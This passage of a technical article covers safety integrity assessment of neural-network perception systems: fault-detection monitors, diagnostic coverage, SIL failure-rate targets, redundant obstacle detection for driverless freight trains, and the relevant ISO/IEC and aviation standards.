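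Their system first checks the range of the internal values. If the top two logits are close, it also runs a set of stored test images. Together, the checks caught 99.67% of the faulty runs that gave a wrong answer. But 5.5% of images triggered the stored tests, and the best set contained about 21 images, so the system would average about 1.2 extra runs per image. Running every image twice would add only one extra run per image, but it would miss a damaged weight that both runs used.

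Joshi examined faults in the monitor's own calculations. In ODIN, a high score indicates a familiar image. In one classifier, fault-free ODIN scores averaged about 0.101 for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but a bit flip could push the score close to 1, making ODIN accept images it should have rejected. In another detector, a low score indicates an unfamiliar image. Its fault-free averages were −172 and −126, but a bit flip produced a score of −220 billion.

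Joshi added two range checks, with limits well beyond the most extreme values from the training images, and injected 2.4 million faults. The results cover only the approximately two million runs that would have been correct without the fault. In those runs, faults changed 4,318 classifications and 5,989 decisions about whether an image was familiar. The checks caught 98.8% of these failures, added less than 1% to the running time, and raised no false alarms in the fault-free runs that Joshi counted.

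The monitor failed more often than the classifier partly because it needs two extra passes through the network, which give faults more chances to affect it. Moving the monitor to a separate chip would protect its own calculations, but it would still evaluate corrupted values if it used logits from the damaged chip.

### Low confidence as evidence of a fault

The results of Gavarini and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a low-confidence alarm should raise the suspicion of a fault. Suppose 1% of faults change the answer, and healthy runs trigger an alarm as often as runs with harmless faults. With the threshold at a 1% false alarm rate, the probability of an alarm during a run with a fault is

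$$0.01 \times 0.34 + 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0133$$

An alarm is therefore only 1.33 times as likely with a fault as without one, similar to the ratios for a wrong answer.

Low confidence is mainly a sign that the answer may be wrong, usually because the input is difficult. High confidence doesn't rule out a fault, because an outdated weights file can produce normal scores. A confidence score is strong evidence of a fault only when a healthy run would almost never produce it, as with an ODIN score near 1 when healthy scores are around 0.1.

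## What this means for integrity assessment

The methods above check outputs from a system that is already running, but an assessor has to decide before the item goes into service whether dangerous failures will be rare enough for the required safety integrity level. Conventional assessment uses one approach for hardware that breaks and another for design mistakes, and a neural network fits neither very well.

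### Failure rates for hardware, rigour for software

For random hardware faults, engineers estimate a rate. They add up the failure rates of the parts, work out which faults would be dangerous, and subtract those that the system detects in time to reach a safe state. The share of dangerous faults that the system detects is its *diagnostic coverage*. If dangerous faults occur at a rate $\lambda_D$ and the coverage is $c$, the rate of undetected dangerous faults is

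$$\lambda_{DU} = \lambda_D\,(1-c)$$

If a chip has one dangerous fault per million hours and a comparator catches 99% of them, undetected dangerous faults occur at a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour. For a safety function that runs continuously, SIL 3 requires fewer than $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour, so this chip would use a tenth of the allowance.

Engineers don't usually calculate such a rate for software. A program doesn't wear out, so they assume that it fails only systematically, and they try to remove its mistakes by reviewing it, testing it and tracing each requirement to the code. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that aviation guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software. The severity of a failure determines the numerical target for the hardware and, separately, how rigorously engineers must develop the software.

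This approach assumes that careful development can produce a program with practically no dangerous mistakes. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a conventional safety-critical program might be perfect, but that failures of machine learning models are too easy to find to expect the same of them.

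The difficulty affects only some parts of the item. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which is identical to the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, treats the C++ libraries that run a network as ordinary software, which existing standards can cover. The trained model is different, partly because engineers can't keep its safety measures separate. Training examples added to reduce one risk may change how the model handles another.

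### Why diagnostic coverage becomes unclear

Diagnostic coverage is a fraction, and for a deep learning item it is unclear what to count on either line of it.

The denominator of the coverage figure should include all dangerous events, mispredictions as well as faults. Suppose a chip has one dangerous fault per million hours, and the network running on it makes one dangerous misprediction per hundred hours. Comparing the outputs of two identical copies catches 99% of the faults and none of the mispredictions. Coverage is then 99% if only faults count, but about 0.01% if mispredictions count too.

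The numerator of the coverage ratio should count only the dangerous events that the system detected, but an alarm during a fault may have nothing to do with the fault. Suppose a confidence monitor cannot detect a damaged weight, but raises false alarms independently on 1% of frames. If the damaged weight stays in memory for ten seconds at 30 frames a second, the chance of at least one alarm in that time is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Counting every alarm during a fault as a detection would therefore give this monitor 95% coverage.

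If a monitor can raise false alarms, its coverage figure means little without its false alarm rate. A monitor that always raises an alarm, for example, has 100% coverage. Conventional comparators rarely have this problem because they almost never raise false alarms.

Whether a fault changes the network's output also depends on the input, so the rate of dangerous faults depends on the network and the driving conditions as well as the chip.

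In the laboratory, engineers can get a meaningful figure by running the same inputs with and without known faults injected and counting only the extra alarms in the faulty runs. TR 5469 suggests changing individual weights as a stand-in for hardware faults and measuring the fraction of failures that still lead to safe behaviour. The result applies only to the kinds of fault injected. Alarm logs from service can't easily confirm it, because they don't show which alarms were due to faults.

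### Treating mispredictions as random failures

ISO 26262 covers random failures only in hardware. Delseny and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap, because machine learning models are stochastic and so have random errors too. They propose that the specification for a network should include an acceptable error rate, as it does for a hardware component.

IEC 61508 already has a suitable quantity, the *probability of failure on demand*, which is the chance that a system fails when something requires it to act. Bensalem and colleagues equate this with a classifier's error rate in use:

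$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)]\; O(x)$$

Here $N(x)$ is the network's answer to input $x$, $f(x)$ is the right answer, and $O(x)$ is the probability that $x$ occurs in use. The bracket is 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right.

For a deterministic network, all the randomness in this formula comes from $O(x)$. Pai makes the same point: a trained network always gives the same response to the same input, but its inputs occur with certain frequencies, so its mistakes do too. These input frequencies are a better reason for using a probability than the claim that models are inherently stochastic. They also mean that the failure rate depends on both the network and its surroundings. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, a network that misses one obstacle in a thousand fails 0.06 times an hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, but 0.001 times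 an hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, take an acceptance test from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety-related sensors. If $L$ is the highest tolerable number of dangerous failures per hour and $D$ is the number of demands per hour, the probability $P$ of a safe output must satisfy

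$$P > 1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

For SIL 3, they require $P$ to be above $1 - 2.5\times10^{-8}$, which means fewer than one dangerous output in 40 million. If every mistake is dangerous, a network that is wrong on 1% of inputs exceeds this limit by a factor of 400,000.

One example is a network that measures distances with normally distributed errors. To meet the SIL 3 figure, the system would have to remain safe for errors of up to about 5.6 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, the system would have to tolerate errors of about 56 cm, which may be feasible. But the calculation depends on the extreme ends of the distribution, where engineers have the least data. A network that occasionally measures the distance to the wrong car would make large errors far more often than a normal distribution implies.

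Morikawa and Matsubara also consider using three or more redundant networks. ISO 26262 classes combinations of three or more independent hardware faults as safe because they are so unlikely. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest treating wrong outputs from independent networks the same way, but acknowledge that it may not be possible to make a network's mistakes as rare as hardware faults. Three independent networks that are each wrong on 5% of inputs would all be wrong on one input in 8,000. If each frame were a separate input, that would happen about every four and a half minutes at 30 frames a second.

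### Treating mispredictions as systematic

By the standard definition, which TR 5469 repeats, a systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, manufacturing process, documentation or similar factors. A misread snowy sign fits this definition well, because the mistake recurs whenever the network receives the same picture. ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for the safety of the intended functionality, treats such cases as performance limitations.

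This classification affects how much credit engineers can claim for redundancy. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) states that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. This restriction makes sense for identical copies of a network, because they all make the same mistakes.

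If mispredictions are systematic, the natural remedy is more rigorous development, and for a network much of that work concerns the data. TR 5469 recommends that engineers start from the hazards in their risk analysis and check four things:

- The data include every scenario that is relevant to safety.
- The test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause each risk.
- There are enough test examples, and they are diverse enough.
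- The results stay the same under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant.

Morikawa and Matsubara adapted Automotive SPICE, a process standard for car software, to neural network training. They also examined four methods for explaining a network's behaviour and found that none could fully replace the usual work of specifying requirements, checking the design against them and testing the internal structure.

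Process evidence shows how carefully engineers worked, but not how often the network will be wrong, so an assessor still needs a measured error rate. Classifying mispredictions as systematic doesn't rule out using one. Pai regards a network's behaviour as systematic and still calculates with probabilities. The classification matters more when an assessor wants to multiply the error rates of several networks, because this requires evidence that the networks make different mistakes.

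### Giving the network no integrity credit

Engineers can avoid having to judge whether the network's output is fault-free by making a conventional monitor responsible for safety. The monitor then has to meet the full safety integrity level, while the network only has to meet ordinary quality requirements. Morikawa and Matsubara consider this the most practical of their five concepts, although it needs extra hardware. The monitor must be sufficiently independent of the network, so engineers have to look for causes that could disable both and for ways a network failure could spread to the monitor.

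The design works when a simple rule is enough to detect danger. If a network controls a robot arm, a monitor can cut the power whenever the arm moves too fast or leaves its permitted area, without knowing why the network gave the command. But to check whether a network is right that the road is empty, a monitor has to look for pedestrians itself. Delseny and colleagues point out that engineers generally use machine learning for tasks it performs better than any conventional method.

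A cautious monitor can also cancel out the network's advantages. TR 5469 warns that limits that are too simple make the whole system behave like the limiter. Delseny and colleagues describe an alternative in which the network controls the machine in normal conditions, and a simpler, more trusted controller takes over when a monitor detects an error. The car or aircraft then performs less well, but only temporarily and when necessary.

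### Confirming a detection over several frames

A system may tolerate a fairly high error rate per image if it doesn't depend on any single image. Pai calculated the acceptable rate for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots also watch for the signs, so a system failure counts as minor, and the target is to miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000.

The network examines 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. If the network misses it in each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of this is

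$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

For $p = 0.1$, the result is 0.005%, a quarter of the 0.02% that the target allows, so by this calculation a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten is good enough. The system would still meet the target with $p$ as high as 0.124.

But the 12 images show the same sign from the same aircraft within a few seconds. If dirt covers the sign in one image, it also covers the sign in the next. The table compares three networks that each miss 10% of images on average.

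| How the misses occur | Images missed | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 10% | 0.005% |
| In every image of 1% of signs, and independently for the rest | 10% | 1% |
| In every image of 10% of signs, and never for the rest | 10% | 10% |

The network in the second row misses 50 times as many signs as the target allows, and the one in the third row misses 500 times as many. A network that always misses a certain kind of sign can meet the target only if that kind makes up no more than one sign in 5,000, even if the network detects all the others.

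Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but reasonably answers that the calculation only sets requirements and that engineers must test the finished system on realistic, correlated images. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the safety target by construction, which is true only if the misses are independent. The second network in the table meets the requirement of at most 10% missed images but fails the target. Pai's separate requirement for the share of missed signs would expose this problem, so an assessor should prioritize that requirement.

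Pai calculates that about 26,400 independent images would be enough to measure the error rate per image to within 1.2 percentage points. But images of unrelated signs can't show whether a network tends to miss the same sign repeatedly. To test for that, testers need images from complete approaches to many different signs.

Requiring six detections is also a compromise. If five were enough, the network could miss about 17% of images under the same assumption, but the system would be more likely to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves false detections for later work and notes that the current requirements are therefore too optimistic.

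### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Suppose a system passes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure probability is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability. For example, after 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about 1% of the time. The same formula bounds the number of failures per hour if $n$ is the number of hours.

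| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 | 15,000 signs |
| Gives fewer than one dangerous output in 40 million | 120 million outputs |
| Has fewer than $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour | 30 million hours |

Thirty million hours is about 3,400 years. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and a single dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

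Engineers can't shorten the test by counting each video frame as a trial, because neighbouring frames tend to contain the same mistakes. The test conditions also have to match those in which the system will operate, since thirty million hours in a dry climate provide little evidence of how it performs in snow.

Safety standards let engineers rely on a component's record in service, an argument called *proven in use*. Morikawa and Matsubara note that the software and the chip must stay exactly the same throughout the period of service, which IEC 61508 sets at a year or longer. Engineers who retrain the network to correct a mistake therefore lose its record.

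Theory doesn't currently offer an easier way to assess integrity. Delseny and colleagues examined a classical bound on how much worse a model can perform in use than on its training data. For a deep network, lowering this bound to about 0.001 percentage points would take roughly $10^{15}$ training examples.

### A freight train that combines six channels

Engineers can try to reach a strict target by combining several weaker detectors. Gleirscher and colleagues applied this idea to obstacle detection on freight trains without drivers, travelling at up to 120 km/h. Their target is fewer than $10^{-7}$ missed obstacles per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. The design has two levels:

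1. Each detection module has two channels with separate cameras and processors. One uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing.
2. If either channel sees an obstacle, the module reports one.
3. The train has three such modules, with differently trained networks and different image-processing software. It brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear.

The train therefore hits an obstacle without braking only if all six channels miss it. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so one module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions too poor for its cameras, twice a day. The rate of dangerous misses is then

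$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4\times10^{-10} \text{ per hour}$$

This is almost 300 times better than the target, which a single module would not meet. The paper gives the single module's rate as $6\times10^{-5}$ per hour, although the stated inputs multiply to about $1.3\times10^{-4}$.

The result depends almost entirely on whether the errors are independent. If the errors of the two channels in each module had a correlation of 0.6, as in the small classifiers that Gottschalk and colleagues tested, the rate would be about $1.2\times10^{-6}$ per hour, 12 times the target, even with three independent modules. If a shared weakness made all six channels miss the same one in a thousand obstacles, such as dark objects on the track at night, the rate would be at least $8\times10^{-5}$ per hour, more than 800 times the target.

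Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of whether the channels within a module are independent. For each image, a program finds the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, engineers retrain or redesign the network. But the test doesn't directly measure whether the channels miss the same obstacles. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so they could fail the test even though they work well. Two channels could also pass the test and still both miss dark objects, for different reasons.

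An assessor could instead count how often the channels miss the same obstacle. If a train meets two obstacles a day, the target allows all six channels to miss together at most about one obstacle in 830,000. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this directly would take 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. The train would need 30 million hours to meet that many, the same time needed to test the whole system.

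Gleirscher and colleagues also propose a way to search for kinds of obstacle that the network doesn't recognise. They divide the images that the network correctly identifies as obstacles into classes, then draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared. They repeat this enough times that an undiscovered kind of obstacle would probably have appeared too. The method shows how thoroughly the tests cover the network, but testers need about three million random images to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one example of a kind that makes up one obstacle in a million.

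The calculation covers only missed obstacles. The train brakes if any of the six channels reports an obstacle, so their false alarms add up. If each channel had one false alarm per 100 hours, at different times, the train would brake unnecessarily about every 17 hours.

Existing railway standards don't cover mistakes from imperfect training, so *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) uses ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, for that part of the assessment. The paper applies the newer standards only to the perception component and assesses the rest of the train's control system conventionally. It concludes that freight and metro trains of this design are certifiable, but not high-speed passenger trains, because existing obstacle detection is reliable enough only up to 120 km/h.

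### What standards and regulators provide so far

The advice in TR 5469 is not binding. The report notes that many AI models are deterministic although their outputs seem probabilistic, and it describes using statistical assumptions from hardware assessment as relatively new. It states that engineers can't obtain a hard upper limit on residual error, but can calculate a confidence interval for the maximum error rate if the test data are similar enough to the data in use. It also suggests including more examples of rare but serious events than would occur naturally.

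TR 5469 describes run-time monitors, programs that look for unfamiliar inputs, outputs outside known limits or unusual values inside the network. It advises engineers to consider which faults a monitor detects, how those faults become visible, how well different monitors perform and what the system should do after an alarm.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a set of technical specifications, is meant to turn this kind of advice into requirements. Part 1 covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples, and the comment period for a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The car industry has had its own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial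 intelligence*, since December 2024.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. According to Pai, the guidance proposes linking numerical safety targets to a model's performance but doesn't explain how to derive performance requirements from those targets. Pai's calculation for the airport signs is an attempt to fill this gap. A joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324, was still unpublished when Pai wrote in 2025.

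### The evidence an assessor can ask for

Since no single figure covers both faults and mispredictions, an assessor can ask for separate evidence about the machine, the network and the monitor.

An assessment of the machine should establish whether it runs the network as specified. Engineers can provide the hardware failure rates, the kinds of fault they injected, the share of those faults they detected and the number of false alarms on fault-free runs. They should also compare the system with a trusted implementation and confirm that it loads the correct weights file. If a check uses a tolerance, the assessor needs to know which faults are too small for it to catch. If engineers test a whole deployment statistically, the assessor needs to know how common a fault must be, and how long it must last, for the test to be likely to detect it.

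The assessor needs the network's rate of dangerous mispredictions in the conditions where the system will operate. The rate should be per sign or obstacle, not per frame, and it should come with an upper confidence bound and separate results for difficult conditions such as snow and darkness. If the testers deliberately included extra examples of rare situations, they have to correct the overall rate for this. They also have to state how often the system will encounter a sign or obstacle, because the assessor needs this to convert the rate into failures per hour.

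The assessor needs to know how often the monitor fails to detect an error and how often it raises a false alarm. Engineers should measure undetected errors separately for injected faults and for the network's own mistakes, because a monitor may detect one kind well and the other poorly. Suppose a network meets one obstacle an hour and misses one in a thousand, and the monitor catches 95% of those misses. Undetected misses then occur at a rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ per hour, 5,000 times the rate of undetected faults in the chip described earlier. Raising the chip's diagnostic coverage from 99% to 99.9% would make almost no difference to the combined rate.

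If the same monitor raised a false alarm for 1% of the obstacles the network detected correctly, fewer than one alarm in ten would indicate a real miss. The network's error rate matters even when a conventional monitor is responsible for safety and the network has no integrity credit, because this rate determines how often the system has to rely on the monitor.
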